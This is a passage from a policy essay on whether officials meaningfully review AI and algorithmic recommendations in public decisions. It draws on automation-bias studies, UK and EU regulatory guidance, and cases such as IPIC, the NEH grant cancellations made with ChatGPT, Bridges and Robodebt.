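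A regulator therefore cannot assume that an official who sees a tool's recommendations will decide more accurately than the tool, or than the official would alone. The Dane County judge outperformed the tool, as the people in the bird experiment did, but seeing its recommendations did not make her significantly more accurate.

The average covers very different tasks, few of which resemble a fine or an asylum claim, and the experiments predate most officials' use of language models. They also measure only accuracy, while a public authority has other obligations, such as respecting an agent's right to a hearing even if a computer could predict the outcome correctly without one.

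### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because people were answering different kinds of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found over-reliance in diagnostic tasks such as flying and medicine, where a correct answer exists and can be found. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in predictions about people's future behaviour, where everybody makes mistakes. Much of a regulator's work involves both. An agent's bank records can show whether he kept a deposit, but whether he will do it again is a prediction. An official might therefore defer to the tool too much on the first question and too little on the second.

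Complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance on automated advice. Participants in the teacher experiment had two pieces of information about each of three people. A caseworker with forty files has far more to read, and the tool's output is the quickest part to absorb. None of the Dutch experiments imitated that pressure, so their results probably overstate how independent officials are on a busy day.

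In experiments, people showed less automation bias when they expected to answer for their decisions. The effect depends on what officials expect to answer for. If the Authority questions an official only when she departs from the tool's advice, following it becomes the safe choice, and accountability strengthens the bias. The fear of supervisors that Niklas reported among Polish clerks would have this effect.

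Disagreeing can also take more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. The task was simple and the participants were not officials, but the same could easily happen to an official who must write a paragraph for every override and nothing when she agrees. However, the Allegheny call workers departed from wrong scores even though they needed permission, perhaps because a child's safety seemed worth the trouble.

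Expertise has no consistent effect. It helped the cadets, and the call workers evidently knew enough to doubt a bad score. But it also gave the Dutch police officers firm views, which made them trust contrary advice less, whether or not the advice was good. Snow interviewed frontline officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews probably understate deference, because officials may not notice or admit it, but her finding fits the Dutch experiments.

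Explaining a tool's advice seems to matter less than many designers hope. Selten and colleagues gave some officers a reason for each recommendation, such as that robbers often escape by motorway, but this did not significantly increase their trust. In *Confirmation bias*, participants who saw arguments did not move significantly further towards wrong answers than the others. Both studies used short explanations, and neither had enough participants to rule out a small effect.

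Experiments are worst at capturing the effect of time. Pilots and doctors, among whom automation bias is well documented, have worked for years with equipment that is nearly always right. Most participants in the Dutch studies encountered the tool for only a few minutes, in a survey. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that officials may defer more as they get used to tools that perform well. If so, an authority that tests its officials in the first month will find less deference than it would in the fifth year.

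### What an authority can assume about its officials

An authority should not assume that its officials will do whatever a tool suggests. The Allegheny workers resisted wrong scores, and the Wisconsin judge often rejected recommendations that were worse than her own judgement. The workers and the judge had information from outside the tool, knew how to use it and had the power to act on it.

An official at the Lettings Authority who has the bank records open when the tool proposes a fine is in much the same position as the officials in these studies. Her position is much weaker if she reads only a summary, because the summary is then her only evidence. None of the studies of officials tested that situation, although authorities now use language models to write such summaries. The nearest evidence is the 1999 flight experiment, in which students missed two in five of the events that the aid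 did not announce, even though they had gauges in front of them.

Because of this uncertainty, an authority that relies on human review to avoid the duties attached to automated decisions cannot cite a general finding that such review works, nor can a claimant cite one that it fails. Allegheny County's experience would help the Lettings Authority only if the Authority's officials can see the records behind a score and have time to read them. The Polish figures would help the agent only if he could also show that the tool was often wrong.

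## What makes human review more than a formality

The Allegheny County workers could see the records behind a wrong score and had the power to override it. Data protection regulators want to require conditions like these, because the rules on solely automated decisions stop applying only when a human takes a meaningful part. If officials merely sign, the authority is making automated decisions, even if it tells the public otherwise.

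### What regulators ask of a reviewer

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. Most of its data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, as Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* notes. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The regulator, the ICO, interprets "meaningful" in its draft guidance of 31 March on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should have the authority and discretion to change the outcome, understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and consider the data behind its output. The review must happen before the decision takes effect, and for every person. Spot checks are not enough, because people whose cases nobody checks get no review. Designing the system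 or typing in the data does not count as involvement in a decision. On this reading, entering people's answers did not by itself make the Polish job-centre clerks meaningfully involved.

Review can still be quick when the facts are simple. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful review, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning.

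None of this is final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. By then a new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) after a public consultation. According to this guidance, human intervention must contribute to the decision and not be merely symbolic, and time pressure or an unclear system can affect the result. The guidance also gives organisations questions and examples about people, technology and design, process, and governance.

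In 2025, the EDPS published a report on common misconceptions about human oversight, and in May 2026 it turned the report into a checklist. The checklist is the most detailed of these documents, but it is not a test of legal compliance.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act starts with the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also let them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This is a modest requirement, because an overseer who has read a warning about automation bias may still have it.

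| Condition | ICO draft | EDPS checklist | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewer can alter the outcome | Reviewer can override an output and halt the whole system without reprisal | Overseer can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system |
| Competence | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Subject knowledge, and training that includes known failures and automation bias | Understanding of the system's capacities and limits, and awareness of automation bias |
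| Information | The data and factors behind the output | Plain-language reasons and a confidence score | Ability to interpret the output correctly |
| Time | No requirement on time per case | A maximum workload for each shift, and breaks after demanding decisions | No requirement on time per case |
| Before the outcome takes effect | Required for every decision | Not a separate item | Required for some biometric identification, which two people must confirm |

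The documents also differ on how much a reviewer should see. The ICO wants her to consider the relevant data, while the EDPS wants the screen to hide sensitive data she does not strictly need. Both are reasonable, but somebody has to decide in advance what she needs, and that decision further limits what she sees. For example, an asylum official who cannot see a health record will not notice that the tool misread it.

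The laws differ most in what happens when human review falls short. In the EU, an authority whose review is a formality is making solely automated decisions, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. In the UK, the same authority may usually continue if it provides certain safeguards, although the rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. The AI Act separately requires human review, and even excellent review does not take a tool off the high-risk list.

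### Employers who believed they were reviewing

Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. These employers used tools that scored applicants on written applications or tests. Most said the tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who advanced.

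The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers facing a high volume of applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of applicants near the bottom. They read the strong applications and approved the rejections, or did not intervene at all. Their employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores.

The ICO gives the example of a manager who sees each applicant's answers and a red, amber or green rating. She has been trained to review every applicant, but she reads only the greens and some of the ambers, then glances at the reds and rejects them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. One recruitment round can therefore include both solely automated decisions and decisions a person reviewed, and a rejected applicant may not have had the careful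 review that a successful one did.

The managers' reasons for skipping files would apply just as well in a benefits office, although the thirty employers who talked to the regulator are not a representative sample and hiring is not a public power. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely, which suggests that some employers do not even claim to review them.

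A tenant whose complaint ranks below 1,000th at the Lettings Authority is in the same position as a red applicant. If an official scrolls past her complaint and clicks "close", the Authority can report that a human closed it, but under the ICO's test that click would be no more meaningful than the manager's. The ICO's draft also treats a hospital's triage of patients by predicted risk as an automated decision if nobody is meaningfully involved, so describing the ranking as mere prioritisation would probably not help the Authority.

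### What officials see in IPIC

IPIC, the Home Office's immigration tool, shows how screen design can affect review. The most detailed public account is Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a group that opposes the tool. It relies mainly on the Home Office's partly redacted training manuals and other official documents.

IPIC has separate sets of rules for different kinds of enforcement, including removal from the UK. A manager sets up a working group and assigns caseworkers to it. A caseworker who opens a removal recommendation sees tabs for personal details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability. The first tab includes name, date of birth, nationality and reference numbers, but the contents of the others are redacted in the available material. She is instructed to check the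 ministry's main case databases as well before deciding whether the recommendation is appropriate.

Other instructions are less detailed. For people who have failed to get status under the EU Settlement Scheme, the post-Brexit scheme for EU citizens living in the UK, Privacy International found no guidance on what caseworkers should consider when accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The manual tells caseworkers to review the data only when they want to change a decision they have already made. For a scheme that lets people report digitally, caseworkers should accept only appropriate recommendations and check that the personal details are correct.

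She then clicks accept, reject or, temporarily, hold. Accepting requires no explanation. To reject a removal recommendation, she has to choose a reason from a menu and may add a written explanation. She must also update the ministry's other databases so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. She has 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection.

It is sensible for the Home Office to ask caseworkers why they reject recommendations, because the answers help it find faults in the rules and data. It told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. In the digital reporting scheme, a caseworker who accepts a recommendation must still set the person up by hand, which gives the caseworker another chance to notice a mistake. Some caseworkers do reject recommendations, as lawyers found in one client's file.

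IPIC appears to satisfy part of the ICO's test. Caseworkers can reject a recommendation before it takes effect, and those who handle removals can look beyond the tool's own screen. The main weakness is that an acceptance in IPIC shows only that somebody clicked, whereas the ICO wants organisations to record how the human was involved. If a migrant later asked whether anyone had considered his health, the ministry might find the answer in its other files, but not in the acceptance.

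The Home Office could also argue that the test doesn't apply. Under the ICO's draft, a system that applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making a decision. The Home Office says that IPIC is not trained and does no profiling. But IPIC's data include criminal records, family and other associations, and markers of poor health, and a rule that weighs these to select people for removal is much less simple than a list of accepted cards. Because the Home Office keeps IPIC's rules secret, outsiders can't tell how far they do this.

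Privacy International concludes that human involvement often appears limited. It infers this from manuals and screenshots, and manuals do not show how carefully caseworkers work. The Home Office could settle much of this, because managers can already produce reports on all activity in the tool over a week, a month or six months. It could publish how often caseworkers accept recommendations and, if it ran an experiment, how often they would have chosen the same people without the recommendations.

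### Why agreeing is easier

Rejecting a recommendation in IPIC may take little extra effort, because choosing a reason from a menu takes seconds. The extra effort matters more when officials must write a paragraph.

Suppose an official at the Lettings Authority has 400 minutes a day for proposed fines and spends 10 minutes on each. If she agrees with every proposal, she finishes 40 files. If one proposal in five is wrong and she spends another 10 minutes writing up each override, she finishes only 33. Her careful work makes her look about a sixth less productive than a colleague who overrides nothing. Being tired or behind her colleague can be enough to make her agree with the tool more often, even if she doesn't trust it.

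Beck and colleagues found this effect in their labelling experiment. An authority can unintentionally build the same pressure into a form. The Home Office's tool for reviewing GPS tags on migrants filled in parts of the outcome form automatically, so reviewers who agreed with it had less to write. The Home Office says it abandoned the tool in August 2023, but Privacy International cites a Home Office letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated recommendation in an individual's case.

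The time limits in IPIC add to the asymmetry. When the recommendation is for removal, a wrong acceptance harms the migrant, while a wrong rejection usually just delays the ministry. Yet caseworkers have only a quarter as long to correct a wrong acceptance as a wrong rejection. The shorter limit may be meant to let the ministry act promptly on accepted cases, but it could still do so in most cases if caseworkers could withdraw an acceptance until somebody had acted on it.

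Requiring a written reason for every decision would make agreeing with the AI take as much effort as overriding it. But if each reason took 10 minutes, an official who agrees could finish only half as many files, and many of the reasons would probably be copied phrases. Requiring reasons for every override and for one in five agreements, chosen at random, would take less time. It would add about two minutes to the average agreement, and officials would know that they might be asked why they agreed.

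### Which remedies work

The EDPS recommends many ways to keep reviewers alert but gives no figures on how well these methods work. The available experiments support some of the methods more than others.

Forming a view before seeing an AI tool's output may reduce the tool's influence but does not always prevent it. In the GPT-3.5 experiment described in *Confirmation bias*, every participant answered before seeing the model's answer, and wrong advice still influenced them. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so it cannot show whether answering first helped. How much work this step adds depends on the tool. An official who must read the bank records anyway can easily write down a provisional view before she sees a proposed fine. If the tool produces a summary, reading the whole file first uses up most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

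Explanations are easy to provide, but the Dutch police study and the GPT-3.5 experiment both found that they had little effect. Neither result justifies giving officials only a score. The Dutch childcare officials were given no reasons that they could check, whereas an official who reads that a flag rests on an unpaid deposit can at least look for the payment. *The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024) reports that Canada's immigration department bars tools that nobody can explain. An explanation helps officials only if they have the records to compare it with and take the time to do so.

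A prompt such as "Have you checked the bank records?" makes agreeing with the tool take slightly more effort. Beck's result shows that a little extra effort can change behaviour, but it concerned effort required to disagree, so it is only indirect evidence that requiring effort to agree would work. Officials will probably learn to click through a prompt that appears on every file. It might work better if it appeared only when the tool's proposal conflicts with the records, although a tool that could detect every such conflict would need less supervision.

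Planted errors measure vigilance better than the ICO's paper record does, and slipping 20 invented files into the 1,000 that officials open would use only 2% of their capacity. The result will be rough. If officials catch 12 of the 20, their true detection rate could be anywhere between about 35% and 80%, and a rise to 15 the following year could easily be chance. The result also won't show whether the tests make officials more careful with real files, though the EDPS evidently hopes they do, since it lists them among its "vigilance aids".

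Lower caseloads address the pressure that the ICO found among hiring managers. Time pressure increases over-reliance, so a limit on caseloads ought to help, but the EDPS suggests no number, and the authority would decide fewer cases. The results of the Home Office's asylum pilot imply that officials spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and 49 with one. If the ministry used all the saved time to assign more work, officials could get through almost 50% more transcripts in the same hours, but would have no spare time to check the summaries. An authority that wants real review has to leave some of the saved time for checking.

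For decisions with legal effects, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review the case independently, with a record of how often they disagree and a procedure for settling disagreements. If each official catches 60% of the tool's wrong proposals, two officials whose mistakes are unrelated would together miss only 16%. But if both have seen the tool's proposal and are inclined to accept it, they may miss the same 40%. The second official should therefore not see the proposal or the first official's answer until she has reached her own conclusion.

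If the Authority fines agents in 30% of the files it opens and a second official repeats the work on each fine, it can open about 770 files instead of 1,000. At the average rate for flagged files, the 230 unopened files would contain about 80 breaches. The second review would also protect only the agents, since no second official would look at complaints that the first one wrongly dismissed. In Allegheny County, involving a supervisor as the second person made it harder to disagree with the tool. If an authority can review only some cases a second time, it would learn more about automation bias by choosing cases in which the official agreed with the tool.

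Of these measures, I expect giving officials the underlying records and enough time to help most. No experiment has isolated their effect, but the Allegheny workers had the records, and the other measures achieve little when officials lack either one.

### Whether anyone can supervise a faster tool

People who think design can make human review real have a reasonable list of what it requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: she has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance), and wants to do the job properly. The regulators' lists cover the first two conditions well but the last less fully. Training alone cannot supply that motivation if the work is dull.

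Faas and colleagues ran four workshops to study how people experience reviewing an AI system's work. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check the system's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes, concentrate on borderline marks, or pick the answers that were easy and enjoyable to check. The workshops were small, and the researchers did not measure which approach caught the most errors.

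Those preferences conflict with the ICO's rule that every person must get a review. Concentrating on borderline cases makes sense if the aim is to correct as many mistakes as possible in a fixed time, and the hiring manager did this when she read the ambers and glanced at the reds. The ICO's rule protects people whom the tool misjudges with high confidence. But if an authority has far more cases than its officials can read, it can satisfy the rule only by reviewing everyone badly.

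The sceptics' strongest point is that if an authority buys a tool to handle cases its officials have no time for, it cannot also promise that they will consider each one properly. If officials at the Lettings Authority spend three hours on each of 1,000 files a year, they have 3,000 hours in total. If a tool then proposes outcomes for all 10,000 complaints, they have 18 minutes for each. Even the ICO concedes that recruitment tools reduce human involvement by design, since employers buy them to save labour.

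Human review can become a formality even when the tool is accurate. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them wrong, and officials spend 20 minutes on each. If they catch six of the mistakes, they have spent about 56 hours of review per correction. It is hard to stay alert when mistakes are so rare. If the tool is wrong much more often, officials have plenty to catch, but then, as the EDPS argues, the authority shouldn't be using it. The EDPS also warns that oversight is not a "silver bullet". Green goes further, fearing that the promise of oversight leads authorities to adopt tools they should have rejected.

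Fifty-five hours may still be justified to prevent a wrongful deportation, but they are harder to justify for a late fee. An official who reads files one at a time will also struggle to find a fault that appears only across many files, such as a tool that gives low scores to complaints in poor English. The EDPS recommends auditing a share of the logs, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. This is a better way to find such faults. An authority needs both kinds of check, because auditing a sample does not give everyone else a review of their own case.

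Officials can therefore give each case a real review when the number of cases is close to what they could decide without the tool. With more cases than that, an authority should accept that it is making automated decisions, which is often lawful in the UK. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that the authority must tell the person about the decision and the factors behind it, and let her respond, contest the decision and have a human look at it again. The authority normally has a month to reply. The human reviewer must be able to change the result and must consider any new evidence the person sends. If 60 of 300 fined agents asked for a review, the Authority would have to carry out 60 thorough reviews instead of 300 hurried ones.

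But this protects only people who know about the tool and can object. Schwarzmann, who represents migrants, writes that none of her clients had been notified that such a tool was used in their case, even as Home Office policies mentioned these tools more often. The rules on fettering still apply, so data protection law may permit an automated fine that administrative law does not.

The Canadian immigration department's ban on automated refusals helps make human review more than a formality, because officers can keep their time for the decisions that could harm someone. This works only if officers treat cases that the software did not approve as undecided.

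## Who must answer for an AI-assisted decision

Suppose the Lettings Authority fines an agent £3,000 for keeping a deposit he is sure he returned. The letter gives an official's name and her reasons but doesn't mention software. Before he can argue that a tool misled her, he has to find out that she used one. He then needs to know what it produced and why she agreed with it. If it was wrong, he also needs to know who must correct the mistake.

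### Finding out that there was a tool

The agent would probably start with the Authority's website, but OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* suggests that he might not find much there. In October 2025 the Australian regulator examined the websites of 23 federal agencies that are legally allowed to make decisions by computer program. Its staff read the agencies' publication plans and AI statements and ran the simple searches that a member of the public might try. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions but did not make clear how. Nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made them, and ten did not mention the subject. The reviewers found no published policy on automated decisions at any of the 23.

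Many of the other 19 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency permitted to automate a decision need not do so. The OAIC checked press articles, independent reviews and submissions rather than asking the agencies, and found two that were probably automating decisions without disclosing it. It could not tell whether the remaining 17 were. Someone who has been fined is unlikely to be able to tell either, since even a regulator that knows the legislation could not.

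The review also covered only agencies that are permitted to let a computer make decisions. An agency generally needs no such permission for a tool that flags cases or summarises files, because an official still makes the decision. The review could therefore have left out agencies that used only such tools.

The OAIC considers that the Freedom of Information Act 1982 already requires agencies to publish how they use automation in decisions and recommendations that affect the public. It wants them to list the decisions they automate, with examples, and to include simple calculators as well as AI. The Act also bars an agency from disadvantaging someone by applying an unpublished rule if she could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had she known about the rule. This might help a benefits claimant who would have sent in her payslips early if she had known that a missing payslip triggered a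 flag. It would not help an agent whose score depends on earlier complaints, because knowing the rule would not have changed those complaints.

Some governments publish registers of their algorithms. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's register, which lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. One of them is Avola, a set of coded legal rules that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Its entry names the data it uses, the relevant legislation, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure, which is more than most of the Australian agencies offered. The researchers asked eight people from the city, its ombudsmen and civil society groups to map how the whole arrangement works. The participants identified dangers that the register alone did not show, including that the system's performance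 might deteriorate and that claimants might be unable to contest a wrong decision.

Eight people are too few to represent a city, but auditors have found similar problems. De Troya and colleagues cite Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which concluded that it was unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. Critics have proposed writing registers for ombudsmen, regulators and campaign groups, who can interpret technical entries on other people's behalf. Registers can also improve an authority's conduct, because staff have to list their tools and consider the risks to fill in the form.

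Even from a perfect register, the agent would learn only that the Authority uses a tool, not that the tool had any part in his fine. The Authority could use the letter to tell him what the tool did. A sentence such as "Software selected this complaint for investigation and proposed a fine of £3,000" would take almost no effort to add to 300 letters, and would be far more useful than a standard warning that the Authority may use AI.

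### What the tool produced and why

The leading European ruling on explanations began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment, and a court agreed that it had not done so adequately. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the court's ruling, but the city refused, saying the company had done enough. She went to court again, and the Vienna judges asked the EU's Court of Justice what she was entitled to know.

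In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result, in a form she could understand. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. The Lettings Authority could, for example, tell the agent that his complaint scored 74, that the tool flags anything from 70, and that it would have scored 61 if two tenants had previously complained about him instead of five. He could then check whether there were five complaints and whether they were about him.

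The company had claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that such a company must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests in each case. National law may not exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a rule. This is an important gain for individuals, because a judge can test the claim of secrecy without publishing the method.

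But the right depends on an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a proposed fine that officials nearly always impose may count as one, but a flag followed by a real investigation probably does not. The GDPR requires an explanation "at least" for automated decisions, which may extend the requirement to other cases, but CK's case did not settle that. Even without an automated decision, the agent can ask for a copy of his personal data, which very likely includes any score attached to his name. He might then learn that he scored 74 without being told why. National legislation can also restrict these rights to protect inspections, so a regulator may be able to withhold even the score.

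Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask an authority for a clear explanation of a decision it took "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, including the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she thinks harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not have to be solely automated, so the right also covers decisions that officials make with a system's help. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded, and other legislation can create further exceptions. Since the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, nobody can count on the right before then.

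It is less clear whether Article 86 covers a decision that follows a flag. Suppose a listed tool flags a benefit claim for possible fraud, and an official then finds undeclared wages and stops the payments. The office would argue that it based its decision on the wage records, not the flag. The claimant could answer that the Article entitles her to an explanation of the system's role in the whole procedure, which began with the flag. The text favors the office, because the right exists only if the decision was based on the system's output. But if the office had suspended her payments as soon as the flag appeared, the suspension would plainly have been based on that output.

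The agent fined by the Lettings Authority has no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, because the list does not seem to include the Authority's tool. If the tool only flagged him, he has no such right under the GDPR either, because an official really made the decision. He still has the official's written reasons, but those need only explain the fine, not how she came to open his file.

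### How a lawsuit brought out the use of a chatbot

An ordinary duty to give reasons can also fail if the reasons given are not the real ones. In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants awarded by the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and public education. One version of the notice told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, but did not mention that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used ChatGPT to sort the grants. According to Government Executive, this came to light through a lawsuit.

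Scholarly associations, a writers' organisation and individual grant holders sued. A court reviewing an American agency's decision normally works from the administrative record, the documents that the decision-makers considered. The government produced 27 documents and presented them as complete. None explained how the grants were selected or mentioned AI. In December 2025 the judge, Colleen McMahon, ordered the government to supplement the record, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs also obtained sworn testimony from the people involved. American courts usually protect officials from such questioning, but here the original record had left out how the decision was made.

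In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, new evidence described by McMahon (2026) showed that the agency's staff had first rated each grant by its connection with diversity programmes and similar subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE staff member with no experience of reviewing humanities projects, then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as not relevant. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He did not define the term, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman legislation, a history of plastics in American cities and recordings of Boston Pops concerts.

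The government could not identify any grant that Fox had decided to keep after disagreeing with ChatGPT. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, disagreed with some of the answers, although nobody had told him that a chatbot wrote them. In an email, he urged DOGE to spare grants with no link to diversity, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the notices, typed McDonald's signature and sent them.

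On 7 May 2026 McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful. She held that DOGE had made the decisions without legal power to do so, and called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf". She also held that the cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment. The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, but she rejected this because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. It was not clear whether the government would appeal when the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* appeared.

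The ruling is limited as a precedent on AI. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "gay" and "tribal", and the judge would probably have reached the same result if Fox had used only that list. The cancellations were unlawful because of who made the decision and on what grounds. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to learn what happened. The plaintiffs were national organisations with lawyers, and more than 1,400 people had the same complaint. An agent disputing a £3,000 fine could not spend months obtaining 3,700 documents from the Lettings Authority.

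### What the record must hold

The judge could examine ChatGPT's answers because Fox had saved them in a spreadsheet beside the grant descriptions. If Fox had used a chat window and kept only a list of grants to cancel, there might have been no evidence that a chatbot's mistake had put Roman legislation on the list. An authority defending its decisions, or a court testing them, needs the same kind of record for every case.

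| What the authority keeps | What a court can test with it |
|---|---|
| The tool's output in this case, with the data or prompt that produced it | Whether the output was plainly wrong, and whether the official's reasons merely repeat it |
| The version of the tool, its settings and the score at which it flags a case | Whether the tool had a known fault at the time, and whether anyone can reproduce the result |
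| Which documents and outputs the official opened, and in what order | Whether she saw the evidence that contradicted the tool |
| Her decision, any departure from the output, and the reason | Whether she used her own judgement |

The version matters because a decision may be challenged months later. Suppose the tool scored the agent's complaint 74 in March and the Authority updated the tool in June. When a tribunal hears his appeal in November, the same complaint scores 66 and would not be flagged. Without a record of the March version, nobody could tell whether the update corrected an error that had affected him. An outside supplier may also withdraw an old language model, and a model that is still available may give a different answer to the same question. The Authority therefore has to save the output itself when the official receives it.

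Caputo proposes a dossier for each AI system that would record its versions. Under the same proposal, an update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would require a new legal procedure, and judges would give more deference to agencies that audit their tools against set standards. An authority could reuse the dossier across thousands of decisions, but it would show a court how the tool usually performs, not whether the official in this case opened the bank statement. The official needs both the dossier and the record of his own file.

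Logging what officials open can feel to them like surveillance, and managers could use the logs to press them to work faster. An authority could limit this by allowing access to the logs only for audits and challenged cases. The logs would also reduce the need to question officials about their private thoughts.

### Why a human check does not answer for the tool

An authority could be at fault even if a complete record proves that an official checked every output. South Wales Police used cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers looked at the images from any match before anyone approached the person. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the system after the cameras had probably scanned him in Cardiff.

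In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the police's use of facial recognition unlawful on several grounds. One was a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The lower court had given weight to the human check, but the Court of Appeal held that this was not enough. People also make mistakes in recognising faces, and the police had never tried to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The supplier had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges understood this, but held that the refusal did not relieve the police of their own duty.

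The Court held that the police had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, without finding that it was. *Bridges* is therefore more useful to the tenant who writes poor English than any right to have an official examine her file, because the Authority can test whether the tool gives complaints like hers lower scores, and an official reading a single file cannot. Race and nationality often affect how well someone writes English, so an English regulator in the Authority's position would have good reason to run that test before using the tool.

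### Robodebt and the missing decision-maker

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when nobody takes responsibility for such questions. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' declared earnings with annual income figures from the tax office. If a recipient did not supply payslips, the system could spread her annual income evenly across the year. For example, someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and went on benefits, had an annual income of A$26,000. Averaging turned this into A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have been working while on benefits, and the system raised a debt against her. The government eventually conceded that it could not lawfully raise debts on this basis. By then it had claimed about A$1.7 billion in such debts from more than 400,000 people.

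The harm in Australia's Robodebt scheme came from simple arithmetic, not AI. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Yet the proposal that went to the Cabinet did not explain that the scheme would rely on averaging. A second department, Human Services, ran the scheme. Each department could treat part of the problem as the other's responsibility, and ministers could point to what officials had told them. Tribunal members ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the government neither appealed nor changed the method, so other people kept receiving demands.

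The commission identified individuals who had failed in their duties. In 2024, Australia's Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct. Responsibility could therefore be established, but only after years of public inquiry. The commission recommended that automated decisions have clear routes of review, that departments explain them in plain language on their websites, and that independent experts have access to the rules and algorithms behind the decisions.

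The opposite failure is to blame the person closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. An indicator light led operators to think that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the command to close it had been sent. Early explanations of the accident emphasised the operators' errors.

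An official at the Lettings Authority could easily be in that position. If she has 40 files to clear in a day and the summary leaves out the agent's bank transfer, the Authority can truthfully say that she made the decision. Her name is on the letter, even though the Authority chose the tool, the workload and the screen. But the idea does not excuse every operator. If the bank transfer was in front of her and she ignored it, most of the blame is hers.

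### Four answers to who is responsible

The case for holding the signing official responsible is that she has the legal power and sees the individual file. Knowing that she will have to justify the fine gives her a reason to read the evidence. The agent also knows whom to address. Italy's 2025 law takes this approach. It works well where she has the records and enough time, but otherwise she could be blamed for errors she had little chance to prevent. An authority that can blame her also has less reason to fix the tool.

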